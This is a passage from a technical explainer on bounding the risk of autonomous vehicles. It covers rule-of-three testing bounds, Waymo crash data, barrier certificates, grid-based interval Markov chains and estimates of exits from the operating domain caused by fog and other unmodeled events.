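That figure is suspiciously low. The calculation assumes that the estimate's error follows a bell curve even far into the tail, and the extreme-value theory holds exactly only for infinitely large batches. Knuth and colleagues check the fit with a statistical test, but passing it shows only that the data did not clearly contradict the assumed distribution, which can't justify one-in-a-million confidence. If the constants are right, the method gives a strong bound on the model's error, but it supports only moderate confidence in the constants.

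### Counting harmless trials

A developer without a trustworthy model can bound the probability of harm by running the system and counting harmful outcomes. Suppose n independent trials produce no harm. If the true probability of harm per trial is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%, since any larger p would make the result even less likely. For large n, the bound is very close to 3/n, which is called the *rule of three*. The drone's 500 flights without a collision would show only that the probability of a collision is below about 0.6% per flight. A million shuttle hours without a collision would give a bound of three collisions per million hours.

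A system's true harm rate must be well below the bound for the system to have a good chance of demonstrating that bound in testing. If the true rate is exactly 3/n, the system has only a 5% chance of completing n trials without harm.

Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation published the best-known application to driving in 2016. In the United States, crashes killed about 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that its fatality rate is no higher, an automated vehicle would need to drive 3 / 0.0000000109, or about 275 million, miles without a fatality. A hundred vehicles driving day and night at 25 mph would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance, which at the time seemed to rule out proving safety by driving alone.

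The rule does not account for where or when the miles were driven. *A Finite-Sampling, Operational Domain Specific, and Provably Unbiased Connected and Automated Vehicle* (Weng, Capito and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car that drives one mile safely from the Empire State Building to Times Square at six in the evening. Under the rule, this mile is enough to claim with 90% confidence that the car causes fewer than 90 million deaths per 100 million miles. The same mile on empty streets at three in the morning would give the same figure.

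The trials also have to involve the same system. Kaindl and Kramer note that an industrial safety standard, IEC 61508, lets engineers estimate failure probabilities from past use only if the software has not changed at all. Read strictly, this rule would reset n to zero after every update. A developer who wants to count miles driven before an update has to argue that the update made nothing worse.

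The rule of three also leaves out everything the developer knew before the test. Bayesian inference can include this knowledge, but the result may depend on details of the prior that nobody could justify. *Conservative Bayesian inference* reduces this problem by asking the developer to state only one or two beliefs, then using the least favourable prior consistent with them.

Suppose design reviews have made the developer 90% sure that the shuttle has at most one collision per million hours, and it then runs for a million hours without one. How sure can the developer be that the rate is at most three per million? The least favourable prior puts the 90% at exactly one per million, and the other 10% just above three per million. The clean record had a chance of about 37% in the first case and 5% in the second. The updated confidence is

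0.9 × 0.37 / (0.9 × 0.37 + 0.1 × 0.05) ≈ 98.5%.

If the developer had been only 50% sure at the start, the final confidence would be 88%. If the target were one per million instead of three, the least favourable prior would put the doubtful 10% just above one per million, where a clean record is almost as likely as at the target. The confidence would then stay at 90% however long the shuttle ran, so testing would not strengthen the developer's belief in the bound they started with.

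### Adding up scenarios

The overall rate doesn't show how harm differs between conditions. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety Assessment with Fully Quantified ODDs*, Smart, Stetson and Jesudesan (2021) propose calculating the risk of an ODD as a sum over its scenarios. If scenario i accounts for a share wᵢ of the hours and has a harm rate pᵢ, the overall rate is the sum of wᵢ × pᵢ. When the shuttle moves to a new route, the developer needs to change only the shares.

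This flexibility requires more data. In the million hours without a collision, school traffic makes up 5%. The rule of three gives a bound of 3 / 50,000, or 60 per million hours, for school traffic, and 3.2 per million for everything else. The weighted sum is 6 per million, twice the bound for the undivided record. With k scenarios weighted by their share of the n hours, and no harm in any of them, the sum is k × 3/n however the hours are divided, so a domain with 100 scenarios has a bound 100 times weaker than the undivided record gives. The overall confidence also falls, because all the separate bounds have to be right. But the separate bounds show the developer where the evidence is thin. If school traffic grows to half the hours, the bound rises to about 32 per million, so the extra testing should go into the end of the school day.

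Weng and colleagues use the record to draw the region as well as to bound the risk in it. They describe traffic by a few numbers, such as the speeds of two cars and the distance between them. From the recorded states they remove any that are linked to a run that ended in a collision, and then fit a shape with dents and corners around the rest. Finally they count N consecutive transitions, in random order, that start and end inside the shape. At confidence 1 − β, they give the bound

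ε ≤ 1 − exp(ln β / N)

on the probability of leaving the set in one step. With β = 0.05, this is the rule of three again. Since all the collisions lie outside the set, the bound covers harm and harmless exits together. Weng and colleagues call such a set *almost invariant*, and apply the method to German motorway data, Waymo's published driving data and two simulators, with up to 17 state variables.

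The method has the attraction of using one set of data to find both where a vehicle is safe and how safe it is there, but the published bound looks too optimistic. The method draws the shape around the same data that it then counts as evidence that the vehicle stays inside, so the recorded safe transitions were bound to pass. The developer should draw the shape with one part of the data and count with another. Transitions recorded moments apart are also far from independent, and shuffling them does not change that. Lastly, Weng and colleagues require the data to follow the normal traffic mix, but they define an almost invariant set by a condition on every state. Transitions sampled from traffic can only support a statement about the average state in that traffic.

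### What driverless fleets have recorded

Waymo, which runs a driverless taxi service in several American cities, has now driven the mileage that seemed out of reach in 2016. It reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. Over that distance, it reports 95% fewer crashes with a serious or fatal injury than human drivers would have had, and 82% fewer crashes with any injury. The human figures come from police reports, and Waymo adjusts them for the parts of each city where its cars drive most.

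Waymo's percentages imply about three serious crashes in all. When events have occurred, the numerator in the rule of three rises from 3 to about 4.7 for one event, 6.3 for two and 7.8 for three. The bounds below follow from these numerators and Waymo's mileage.

| City | Miles (millions) | Serious crashes | 95% upper bound, per million miles | Human rate, per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
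| Phoenix | 92.1 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 2 | 0.08 | 0.39 |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.22 |
| All | 271.3 | 3 | 0.03 | 0.21 |

The total is impressive, with an upper bound at about a seventh of the human rate. In Atlanta, though, 8.6 million miles is too few to rule out a rate worse than that of human drivers, even with no crashes in this category. Waymo reports a 100% reduction for Atlanta and 89.5% for Phoenix, but the Atlanta figure rests on much less evidence. The counts may also rise a little, since Waymo leaves a crash out of this category until it has the police report.

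Waymo selects and analyses these data itself. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), provides an outside comparison using crashes from 2021 to 2024. Companies had to report even trivial contacts to the federal regulator, whereas human drivers fail to report many real crashes. The researchers therefore read the account of each incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. Only 22% of 736 incidents met or might have met that standard. On this basis, Waymo's driverless cars had a crash rate 68% lower than human drivers in the same areas and years, excluding motorways. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 and 4.06 crashes per million miles.

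The comparison is not wholly independent of Waymo, because the companies wrote the accounts and Waymo supplied its own mileage. Teoh and colleagues could not calculate rates for the other companies because they publish little or no mileage. Still, a separate team using a different definition of a crash also found a large reduction, so it is hard to attribute the whole effect to Waymo's choices.

Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crash in the federal reports for the period, during which Waymo's cars drove about 50 million driverless miles, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than human drivers*. The rule of three gives an upper bound of six fatal crashes per 100 million miles, far above Kalra and Paddock's human rate of 1.09 deaths over the same distance. So the study provides good evidence about crashes in general but almost none about fatal ones. Waymo's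 271.3 million miles come close to Kalra and Paddock's requirement, but that requirement was for miles with no fatalities, and Waymo's headline category combines deaths with serious injuries.

The results also differ between cities. ConsumerAffairs reports a crash rate 76% lower than human drivers' in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. No single percentage describes the system in every city, and a fleet's average may not hold when it moves to a new one.

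These records also count crashes during driverless operation without separating those inside the tested conditions from those that happen after the vehicle leaves them. The rates are therefore closer to a total probability of harm than to the guarantee's bound p on harm inside the region. Passengers care about the total, but a developer can't tell from it whether to improve the driving in clear weather or the response to fog.

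### Why only a uniform bound carries forward

Knuth and colleagues' error bound applies at every point in the region, while the crash rates and the rule of three give averages over the mix of conditions the vehicles met. The difference matters when a developer wants to extend a guarantee from one step to many.

A uniform bound p on the risk of harm per step gives a total risk of at most p × T over T steps, because it holds in whatever state the shuttle has reached. An averaged bound covers the first step if the shuttle starts in a typical test state. But that step changes the probabilities of the different states, and the bound may not hold under the new probabilities.

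The chain from the last section has a harm rate of 1 in 10 million per step at the centre of the region and 1 in 100,000 at the edge. If a thousand shuttles all start at the centre, the average harm rate in the first step is 1 in 10 million. After one step, about one shuttle has moved to the edge, which raises the average by 10%. The average then settles at about 1.1 in 10 million, with one shuttle in 950 at the edge.

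A developer who tests the fleet for long enough will measure this average. Over 1,000 steps starting from the centre, it gives a probability of harm of about 0.00011, which is close to the true value. The uniform bound of 1 in 100,000 per step gives 0.01, about 90 times too high. As long as the fleet keeps operating as it did in the tests, the average gives the better estimate.

Now suppose the shuttles move to a street with tall buildings, where satellite positioning is poor, and half of them are at the edge at any moment. The average harm rate rises to about 5 in a million per step, 46 times what the developer measured, even though no shuttle has become worse or left the region. A single shuttle that resumes service at the edge after a stop faces an even higher rate in its first step, 1 in 100,000, but the uniform bound holds in all these cases.

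A bound on average harm can be extended to cover a limited change in how common each condition is. If no condition becomes more than C times as common as it was in testing, each one contributes at most C times as much harm as before, so the new average is at most C times the old one. In the earlier example, the shuttle's school traffic went from 5% to 50% of its hours, so C was 10. The measured rate of 1.45 collisions per million hours then gives a bound of 14.5, and the true rate was 5.5. But justifying C requires a forecast of the conditions the shuttle will meet.

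Such a forecast is especially difficult when the system chooses its own states. A planner searches for states that look good, and a state can look good because the model is wrong about it. Knuth and colleagues suspect that the standard planner found arm movements quickly because it exploited errors in the learned model where there was no data. A low average error over random states doesn't guarantee a low error at the states the planner picks, but a uniform bound covers any state it picks inside the region.

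Developers can get some of the benefits of both kinds of bound by dividing the region and testing each part separately. For the shuttle at the edge, the rule of three requires 300,000 harmless steps to support a bound of 1 in 100,000. In ordinary service, a shuttle is at the edge in only one step out of 950, so collecting that many would take 285 million steps, or 330 days of continuous driving if a step lasts a tenth of a second. On a test track, engineers can add an artificial position error to hold the shuttle at the edge. They could then collect the steps in about eight hours, though it would take longer if they spaced the trials out to make them independent.

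The result for the edge is still an average, for instance over position errors between 40 and 50 centimetres. The shuttle would also probably fail the test, because its true harm rate at the edge is exactly 1 in 100,000, and at that rate it would get through 300,000 steps without harm only one time in twenty. The developer could accept a looser bound at the edge, or shrink the region to the centre, where the harm rate is a hundred times lower, but then every move to the edge would count as an exit.

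## Bounding the chance that the system leaves the region by itself

Deriving an exit bound for the shuttle seems circular, because the developer has to use a model that is reliable only inside the certified region to predict how likely the shuttle is to leave it. If the model can't describe a shuttle whose position error has reached 60 centimetres, it is natural to doubt its prediction of how often the error gets that large.

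The prediction is not circular, because every step it uses, up to and including the one that first takes the shuttle out of the region, starts from a state inside it. For each inside state, the developer needs to know how likely the shuttle is to move to every other inside state and how likely it is to land outside. The developer does not need to know how the shuttle behaves after that, since it makes no difference to whether the shuttle has left.

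### Only steps that start inside matter

Let eₖ(x) be the probability that a shuttle now in the inside state x leaves within k steps. With no steps left, this is 0. Otherwise the shuttle either lands outside in the next step, or lands on some inside state y with k − 1 steps to go:

eₖ(x) = P(outside | x) + Σ P(y | x) × eₖ₋₁(y),

where the sum runs over the inside states. Every probability on the right-hand side belongs to a step that starts inside.

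The three-state chain shows this. Its table has rows for the centre and the edge but none for a shuttle that is already outside, and the calculation doesn't need one. Within one step, a shuttle at the centre can't leave, and a shuttle at the edge leaves with probability 0.05. Within two steps, the probability of leaving is 0.001 × 0.05 = 0.00005 from the centre and about 0.0525 from the edge. Within 1,000 steps, it is 0.0512 from the centre.

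Two models with the same dynamics at every state inside the region give the same probability of leaving it, even if they differ outside. This is the *stopped-process argument*, and it lets Xue use a copy of the system that freezes on leaving the region, without modeling what happens outside.

The step that crosses the limit starts inside the region and ends outside it. An error bound like the one Knuth and colleagues derived covers this step, since their bound applies whenever the present state is in the region, even if the next state is outside it. If the model predicts a position error of 49 centimetres and may be wrong by two centimetres, the developer has to count that step as a possible exit.

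### Where the argument fails

The model has to be accurate at every inside state, including those the shuttle rarely visits. All exits in the chain happen from the edge, so a model with an excellent average score could still get them badly wrong. The data must also include the steps that ended outside, because deleting every run that left the region produces a model in which the shuttle never leaves.

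The present state must also contain everything that affects the next step. *A Unifying Perspective for Safety of Stochastic Systems* (Laurenti and Lahijanian, 2023) assumes, as is common, that random disturbances are independent from one step to the next. This assumption fails for satellite positioning, because a row of tall buildings disturbs it for the length of a street. On the street from the earlier example, with half the shuttles at the edge at any moment, about 2.5% would leave in each step, and almost none would stay inside for 1,000 steps. The exit bound fails there because the chance of moving from the centre to the edge is no longer 0.001. The developer has to add the type of street to the state or exclude such streets from the region.

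Small errors also accumulate. If the model's probability for any set of next states is off by at most ε, the exit probability over T steps can be off by as much as ε × T. Suppose the chain had a direct route from the centre to the outside, taken once in 10,000 steps, that the developer had missed. The exit probability over 1,000 steps would be about 14% instead of 5%, and a test of 10,000 steps at the centre would fail to reveal the route more than a third of the time. By the rule of three, the developer would need 300,000 steps without such a jump to show that it adds at most one percentage point. (Fog is a jump of this kind, and events that the model leaves out altogether need their own estimate, which comes in the next section.)

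A discrete-time model can also miss brief exits from the region. Xue (2026), in *Sufficient and Necessary Smooth Barrier-Like Conditions for Continuous-Time Finite-Horizon Safety Verification*, notes that discrete-time methods often check safety only at the sampling instants, whereas a continuous-time analysis has to cover the whole path. If the shuttle's position error passes half a metre and comes back within a tenth of a second, the chain doesn't record an exit. To allow for this, a developer can shrink the region by the largest distance the error can move in one step.

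Some published guarantees bound the chance that the system is outside the region at each time step, rather than the chance that it ever leaves. *Probabilistic model predictive safety certification for learning-based control* (Wabersich, Hewing and colleagues, 2019) describes a filter that checks each action of a learning controller and overrides it when necessary. The paper's safety condition requires the state to be within its limits with at least a given probability *at each time step*. A system can meet this condition at 99% and still be almost certain to leave at some point. If it had an independent 1% chance of being outside the limits at each step, it would stay inside for 1,000 steps in only about one of every 23,000 runs.

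Wabersich and colleagues make a stronger assumption about the model, which is more useful here. They require one error bound to hold for all states and steps together, with a single probability that covers the unknown parameters. A developer who has such a bound with 95% confidence counts the remaining 5% only once, however long the horizon is.

### A risk score for every state

The chain has two inside states, so a computer can run through the steps instantly. A real shuttle's position and speed vary continuously, and Laurenti and Lahijanian point out that an exact calculation would involve uncountably many states. Engineers therefore calculate an upper bound on the chance of leaving the region. One of the main tools is the *barrier certificate*, a function B that assigns a number to each state, much like a risk score, and must meet three conditions.

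- B is at least 0 at every state.
- B is at least 1 at every outside state that the system can reach in one step from inside.
- From any inside state x, the expected value of B after one step is at most B(x) + c, where c is a constant that is not negative.

The bound follows in four short steps. First, freeze the system at its first exit. Its score then stops changing, so the expected score rises by at most c in every step, whether or not the system has left. Second, over T steps the expected score can therefore rise from B(start) to at most B(start) + c × T. Third, the final score is at least 1 in every run that has left and at least 0 in every other run, so its expected value is at least the probability of having left. Fourth, putting the two together gives

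P(E ≤ T) ≤ B(start) + c × T.

The second condition is the only assumption the proof makes about the outside of the region. The proof also doesn't depend on how the developer found B, so a sceptical regulator can check the three conditions without examining the search.

Laurenti and Lahijanian use an example that can be worked by hand. A number starts between −0.25 and 0.25, and each step adds a normally distributed disturbance with a standard deviation of 0.1. The region runs from −1 to 1, and the horizon is 10 steps. The score B(x) = x² is never negative and is at least 1 outside the region. Each step raises the average of x² by the variance of the disturbance, so c is 0.01. The starting score is at most 0.0625, so the exit probability is at most 0.0625 + 10 × 0.01 = 16.25%.

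The true probability is about 1.2%, so the bound is valid but roughly 14 times too high. The excess comes from the third step of the proof. A run that ends at 0.5 has not left the region, but it still adds 0.25 to the expected score, so the bound counts it as a quarter of an exit.

A good certificate B stays low in the middle of the region and rises gradually towards the edge. If B were 0 everywhere inside and 1 outside, no inside run would contribute anything, but c has to cover the worst inside state. From the edge of the region, the next disturbance takes the number outside about half the time, so c becomes 0.5 and the bound passes 100% after two steps.

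### The exit bound for the chain

For the chain, let B be 0 at the centre, b at the edge and 1 outside. B is also 0 for a run that has ended in harm, because that run ended without an exit. A sensible choice for b is the probability that a shuttle at the edge goes outside before it returns to the centre, which is 0.05 / 0.95001, or about 0.0526.

At the edge, the expected score after one step is 0.04999 × 0.0526 + 0.05 × 1 ≈ 0.0526, so it does not grow. At the centre it rises from 0 to 0.001 × 0.0526, or about 0.0000526, and this is c. A shuttle that starts at the centre therefore leaves within 1,000 steps with probability at most

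0 + 0.0000526 × 1,000 ≈ 5.3%.

This bound is very close to the exact value of 5.12%, because the shuttle spends nearly all its time at the centre, where its score is 0 and grows by exactly c. If the shuttle starts at the edge, its starting score adds 5.3 percentage points to the bound, bringing it to about 10.5%.

The barrier gives a more useful bound than the worst one-step exit probability because it accounts for how rarely the shuttle reaches the edge. That worst probability is 0.05, and multiplying it by the number of steps gives 100% after 20 steps. This is the zero-or-one certificate again, which fails because it treats the shuttle as if it were always at the edge.

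The result is still not reassuring, because 1,000 steps of a tenth of a second last less than two minutes. A better certificate would not help, since the chain really does leave that often. The developer would have to improve the positioning or widen the range of errors that testing covers.

### Growth limits from Kushner onwards

If c is 0, the bound no longer depends on the horizon, and the probability that the system ever leaves the region is at most B(start). This is a case of *Ville's inequality*, which applies to any non-negative *supermartingale*, a score whose expected value never rises. For example, a gambler who starts with 5 pence, can't go into debt and plays only fair or unfavourable games has at most a 5% chance of ever holding a pound.

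Prajna, Jadbabaie and Pappas built the best-known safety certificates on this idea and published the full framework in 2007, but the requirement is severe. In the chain, a certificate with c = 0 must have a score of at least 0.998 at the centre, because 99.8% of runs eventually leave and the rest end in harm first. An early paper by Santoyo, Dutreix and Coogan, *Verification and Control for Finite-Time Safety of Stochastic Systems via Barrier Functions* (2019), cites a result by the control theorist Harold Kushner that no supermartingale exists on a bounded region where the noise never vanishes. A constant score of 1 does qualify, but it gives a bound of 100%. With normally distributed disturbances, for example, every step has some chance of a jump large enough to leave the region, so one eventually happens. A horizon-free bound suits a system that settles down inside its region, such as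 a shuttle coming to rest at a stop.

Steinhardt and Tedrake relaxed the condition in 2012 by letting the expected score rise by a constant c per step, which gives the bound derived above. They called such a process a *c-martingale*. However, the bound grows linearly with T and eventually exceeds 100%.

In a fuller paper, *A Barrier Function Approach to Finite-Time Stochastic System Verification and Control* (2019), Santoyo and colleagues return to a condition that Kushner had studied in work on stochastic stability. The condition requires the expected score after one step to be at most a × B(x) + c, where a is at most 1. When a is below 1, a high score tends to fall, which fits a system that steers itself towards the middle of its region.

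- If c is at most 1 − a, the exit probability is at most 1 − (1 − B(start)) × (1 − c)ᵀ.
- If c is larger than 1 − a, it is at most aᵀ × B(start) + c × (1 − aᵀ) / (1 − a).

The formula for small c is easy to understand if B is exactly 1 outside the region, so that the safety margin, 1 − B, is zero there. The condition then implies that the expected margin after each step is at least 1 − c times its previous value. After T steps it is at least (1 − B(start)) × (1 − c)ᵀ, and only runs still inside the region can have any margin left.

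For the chain, almost the same scores satisfy this condition, with c again about 0.0000526. The bound over 1,000 steps falls from 5.3% to 5.12%, which matches the exact value to two decimals. The improvement is larger over long horizons. At 20,000 steps, the straight-line bound is useless at 105%, while the discounted bound is 65.1% and the true probability is 65.0%. Santoyo and colleagues report that their bounds are never worse than those from c-martingales and are often better when the noise is strong.

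Xue's 2024 paper also allows a to exceed 1, so the expected score may grow in proportion to its current value. More functions then qualify as certificates, but the bound can grow geometrically with T.

The same paper also gives *lower* bounds on the exit probability. If a certificate gives only an upper bound of 16%, the developer can't tell whether the system is dangerous or the certificate is poor. For a lower bound, Xue looks for a function that never exceeds some ceiling but rises on average by at least a fixed amount in every step from an inside state. The system is unlikely to stay inside for long, because the function's average would then exceed the ceiling. If we ignore the small chance of harm, the chain takes 19,020 steps on average to leave from the centre, and this method then shows that at least 81% of shuttles leave within 100,000 steps. The simplest version of the method gives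 no useful bound over 1,000 steps.

### Searching for a certificate

Santoyo and colleagues look for B among polynomials. A polynomial that is a sum of squares, such as (x − 1)² + x⁴, is never negative, and computers can search for such polynomials efficiently with *semidefinite programming*, a standard kind of convex optimisation. The three conditions on B each require some expression to be non-negative over some set, so engineers can rewrite them as sum-of-squares conditions when the system's equations are also polynomial. If the noise is normally distributed, the expected value of B after one step has an exact formula.

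Finding the certificate is no longer a convex problem if the computer must also choose the discount factor, so Santoyo and colleagues try a range of values one by one. For each value, they minimise the sum of the starting score and c, because the actual bound would be harder to minimise. They call this a heuristic. They can also adjust the controller and the certificate in turn to search for a controller that makes exits rarer.

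A numerical search can return a poor bound even when a much better one exists. Laurenti and Lahijanian ran a search for their drifting number and report that polynomials of degree 2 gave an upper bound of 99.9% on the exit probability. But x² is a polynomial of degree 2, and it gives a bound of 16.25% by hand, which is better than even their degree 4 result of 17.25%. The poor figures must come from the search, not from a lack of good polynomials. A developer who gets a disappointing bound should try a few simple functions before concluding that the system is the cause.

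Raising the degree above 8 barely improves Laurenti and Lahijanian's bound, which is 16.2% at degree 8 and 16.1% at degrees 12 and 16. The bound seems to have stopped improving far above the true probability of 1.2%. They attribute this to using a fixed B and a single constant c for the whole region, and show that certificates of this type need not approach the true probability.

In principle, the loss disappears if B may depend on the time left. The exact exit probability eₖ(x) is then a valid certificate. It is never negative, we can set it to 1 outside the region, and by its recursion, its expected value doesn't grow from one step to the next. Its starting value is exactly the probability we want to bound. *On the Construction of Barrier Certificate* (2025) starts from this recursion, known as *dynamic programming*, to build finite-horizon certificates.

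Xue (2026) proves a corresponding result in continuous time. Suppose the region is bounded with a smooth boundary, the noise acts in every direction at every point, and the exit probability is strictly below the target from every starting state. Then a time-dependent polynomial certificate must exist. If the equations of motion are polynomial and the sets have suitable algebraic descriptions, a search through higher and higher degrees will eventually find one. Xue also cites earlier work that gives necessary and sufficient conditions for discrete time.

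This improves on methods that might fail even for a safe system. But a developer who has failed at degree 12 still can't tell from it whether to try degree 14 or redesign the shuttle, since the required degree may be higher than any computer can handle. The noise requirement also excludes many vehicle models, because in them random forces affect the speed directly and the position only through the speed.

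### Dividing the region into cells

The other main approach is to cut the region into small cells and treat each one as a single state of a Markov chain. Our three-state chain already does this crudely, since "edge" stands for every position error close to half a metre. A shuttle at 49 centimetres is more likely to leave than one at 41, so no single probability is right for the whole cell. A careful developer instead uses an interval that contains the probability for every point in the cell, which makes the model an *interval Markov chain*.

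Suppose a shuttle at the centre moves to the edge with a probability between 0.0008 and 0.0012. From the edge, it goes outside with a probability between 0.04 and 0.06, stays at the edge with a probability in the same range, and returns to the centre with a probability between 0.88 and 0.92. To get an upper bound on exits, the computer uses the worst combination that adds up to 1. It assigns as much probability as the interval allows to the most dangerous destination, then to the next most dangerous, and so on. At the edge, this gives 0.06 for outside, 0.06 for staying and 0.88 for the centre. If we again ignore harm, the exit probability over 1,000 steps is at most 7.4%. The most favourable combination gives a lower bound of 3.3%.

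In *Safety Verification of Unknown Dynamical Systems via Gaussian Process Regression* (2020), Jackson, Laurenti and colleagues extended this method to systems whose equations are unknown. They describe theirs as the first technique of its type to do so. *Gaussian process regression* fits a function to noisy data and gives, at each point, a best estimate and a standard deviation that grows with distance from the data. The true function lies within a known multiple of the standard deviation everywhere in the region at once, with probability at least 1 − δ, but only under certain assumptions.

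For each cell, the computer then works out where the learned function sends the cell's points, called the image, and how large the error could be there. If the image is farther from another cell than the possible error, a move to that cell is very unlikely. If the image lies well inside the other cell, the move is very likely. If the image straddles the border, the interval for the move's probability runs from 0 to 1, and the computer uses the worst case.

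Everything outside the region becomes a single state that the system can enter but never leave. The interval for the probability of entering this state can be computed without a model of the outside, because that probability is 1 minus the probability of landing inside the region. This is the stopped-process argument applied to a grid. It also suits the regression, whose error bound holds only on a closed and bounded set.

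The main assumption is a limit on how sharply the unknown function can vary, as measured by its *norm*. Researchers often choose this limit by rules of thumb. *Formal verification of unknown dynamical systems via Gaussian process regression* (Jackson, Laurenti and colleagues, 2022) improves on this by deriving a formal upper limit. But that limit depends on the largest value the function takes in the region, and one way the paper suggests to bound that value uses a Lipschitz constant, which limits how steep the function can be. So the developer may still have to supply a limit on steepness, as Knuth and colleagues did.

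Another difficulty is that this method multiplies probabilities along a path as if each step brought a new error. Jackson and colleagues study machines that move deterministically and have noisy sensors, so the intervals express uncertainty about the learned function, not randomness in the machine. If the function is wrong in one cell, it is wrong on every visit to that cell. It would be safer to count each cell's possible error once and add up the probabilities.

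Their largest case study is a nonlinear system with two state variables, each between −2 and 2. The goal was to use 2,000 data points to find the starting states from which the system would, with at least 95% probability, reach a target without entering a forbidden area or leaving the region. They divided the region into a grid of 16,384 cells, each about 0.03 wide, and the calculation took 91.2 hours on an eight-core computer. The method sorted the cells into those that certainly meet the requirement, those that certainly don't, and those left undecided. More cells were undecided with no time limit than for a single step, because small uncertainties at each step accumulated.

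### Accuracy, cost and the number of variables

Laurenti and Lahijanian applied both approaches to their drifting number, so the results can be compared directly. They report probabilities of staying inside the region, which are converted here into bounds on the probability of leaving within 10 steps.

| Method | Upper bound on exit |
|---|---|
| Zero-or-one certificate | 100% |
| Neural network certificate | 19.8% |
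| Polynomial certificate, degree 4 | 17.3% |
| Polynomial certificate, degree 16 | 16.1% |
| Grid of 20 cells | 24.9% |
| Grid of 100 cells | 2.5% |
| True probability | 1.2% |

The coarse grid gives a looser bound than most of the certificates, but the fine grid's bound is more than six times tighter than the best certificate's. Laurenti and Lahijanian prove that the grid's bound approaches the true probability as the cells shrink. We can't tell from one example in one dimension how large the difference usually is, and in our chain a certificate with two scores was almost exact. Certificates work well when the system spends most of its time in states with a low score, and poorly when it wanders away from them.

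The grid's accuracy requires a lot of computation. A certificate requires one optimisation, though sometimes a hard one, whereas a grid requires a small calculation for every cell at every step. For learned systems, most of the computation goes into bounding the error for each cell beforehand. In Jackson and colleagues' smaller tests, with 200 data points and 1,601 cells, bounding the errors took about eight minutes and the final calculation took less than a quarter of a second. The large case study had ten times as many data points, and bounding the errors took about 20 seconds per cell, compared with 0.3 seconds in the smaller tests.

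The number of state variables affects computing time most. The case study used 128 divisions along each axis. With a third variable, the same grid would have about 2.1 million cells and, at 20 seconds per cell, would take 16 months to process. A fourth variable would increase that to 170 years. Knuth and colleagues' drone had six state variables. Engineers can split a system into parts or simplify its model, but Laurenti and Lahijanian still regard the growth in cells as a problem.

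Certificates scale better, up to a point. A polynomial of degree 8 has 45 coefficients in two variables and 3,003 in six, which is manageable. In 17 variables, the largest number in Weng and colleagues' traffic data, it has about a million. Using a neural network as the certificate doesn't avoid the problem, because the effort of proving that the network meets the three conditions throughout the region also grows exponentially with the number of variables.

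For the shuttle, it makes sense to try a certificate first, because it takes little computation and is easy for others to check. If the bound is too high, a grid over the one or two variables that drive most exits, such as position error and speed, could give a much lower one. The developer would then have to show that the remaining variables can't make an exit more likely than the intervals allow.

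## Estimating exits caused by events the model leaves out

The certificate for the three-state chain bounds exits caused by a growing position error, but not exits caused by fog, which the chain leaves out. If fog takes the shuttle outside with probability f in each step, whatever its position error, the expected score can rise by c + f per step instead of c, and the bound over T steps becomes B(start) + (c + f) × T. Improving the certificate won't help estimate f, because two towns with very different weather can have the same chain.

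If the developer added visibility to the state, a certificate would cover fog as well. But the larger model would include the probability that fog arrives, which someone would still have to estimate from weather records. Power cuts, road works and changes in how people drive raise the same problem.

### Listing the assumptions

The developer starts by listing every assumption behind the region, including those that seem too obvious to mention, such as working traffic lights. The developer then needs a source for estimating how often each assumption fails. The list will be incomplete, so the total estimated exit rate also needs an allowance for causes that aren't on it, and a stated confidence.

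| Assumption | What can break it | Source of frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility is at least 200 metres | Fog, smoke | Weather records for the hours of service |
| Traffic lights work | Power cuts | The utility's outage statistics |
| Lanes match the map | Road works | Permits, and the shuttle's own logs |
| A remote operator answers promptly | A surge in requests, a network failure | Logs of response times, including the worst days |
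| Other drivers behave as they did in the tests | People getting used to the shuttle | Repeated measurements on the road |

Utility records may count customers without power instead of dark traffic lights, and permit records miss emergency repairs. A change in human behaviour has no clear starting date, so the developer could measure how often drivers cut in front of the shuttle and count an exit once the rate passes the highest one seen in testing.

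### The arithmetic for fog

Suppose a weather station beside the route has kept records for ten years. In the 40,000 hours when the shuttle would have been running, visibility fell below the limit 40 times, or once per 1,000 hours. The true rate may be higher, because these records are only a sample. The method behind the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of 52 for a count of 40, which corresponds to a rate of 52 / 40,000, or 0.0013 per hour. At that bound, the probability that fog takes the shuttle outside its operating domain during a ten-hour day is at most 1.3%.

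That figure is an average over the year. If 30 of the 40 arrivals came between November and January, which is a quarter of the hours, the bound for those months is about 0.0041 per hour, three times the yearly figure. A guarantee that has to hold on any day of the year must use the November to January figure.

The calculation also treats the arrivals as independent, but fog often returns several mornings in a row. Forty arrivals in eight foggy weeks provide less information than 40 scattered over ten years, so the uncertainty is larger than the formula gives.

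### Causes that nobody has listed

A developer can apply the rule of three to causes missing from the list. If no such cause has taken a shuttle outside its certified domain in n hours, the rate of these exits is at most 3/n per hour, with 95% confidence, but choosing n is difficult.

Suppose the invented fleet's million hours came from 100 shuttles in one town, all running during the same 10,000 hours. For causes that affect shuttles one at a time, n is a million and the bound is three exits per million hours. A regional cause affects all 100 shuttles together, so n is only 10,000 and the bound is 3 / 10,000, or 0.0003 per hour, which is a hundred times higher. Nobody knows in advance which kind an unlisted cause will be, so the developer should use the higher figure.

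The allowance will be too low if an exit happened without anyone noticing, because the count of zero is then wrong. It will also be too low if the developer adds each surprise to the list and then resets the count of surprises to zero. A surprise belongs on the list, but it should also stay in the count, because the allowance estimates how often *new* causes appear. With two surprises in 10,000 hours, the numerator rises from 3 to 6.3.

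Fog and the allowance together give at most 0.0016 exits per hour. Over the chain's 1,000 steps, which last 100 seconds, they add at most about 0.004 percentage points to the 5.3% from position error, so the developer should fix the positioning first. But if better positioning cut those exits to one in 10,000 hours, exits from causes outside the model could be up to 16 times as frequent as those from position error, and further work on the certificate would hardly change the total exit rate.

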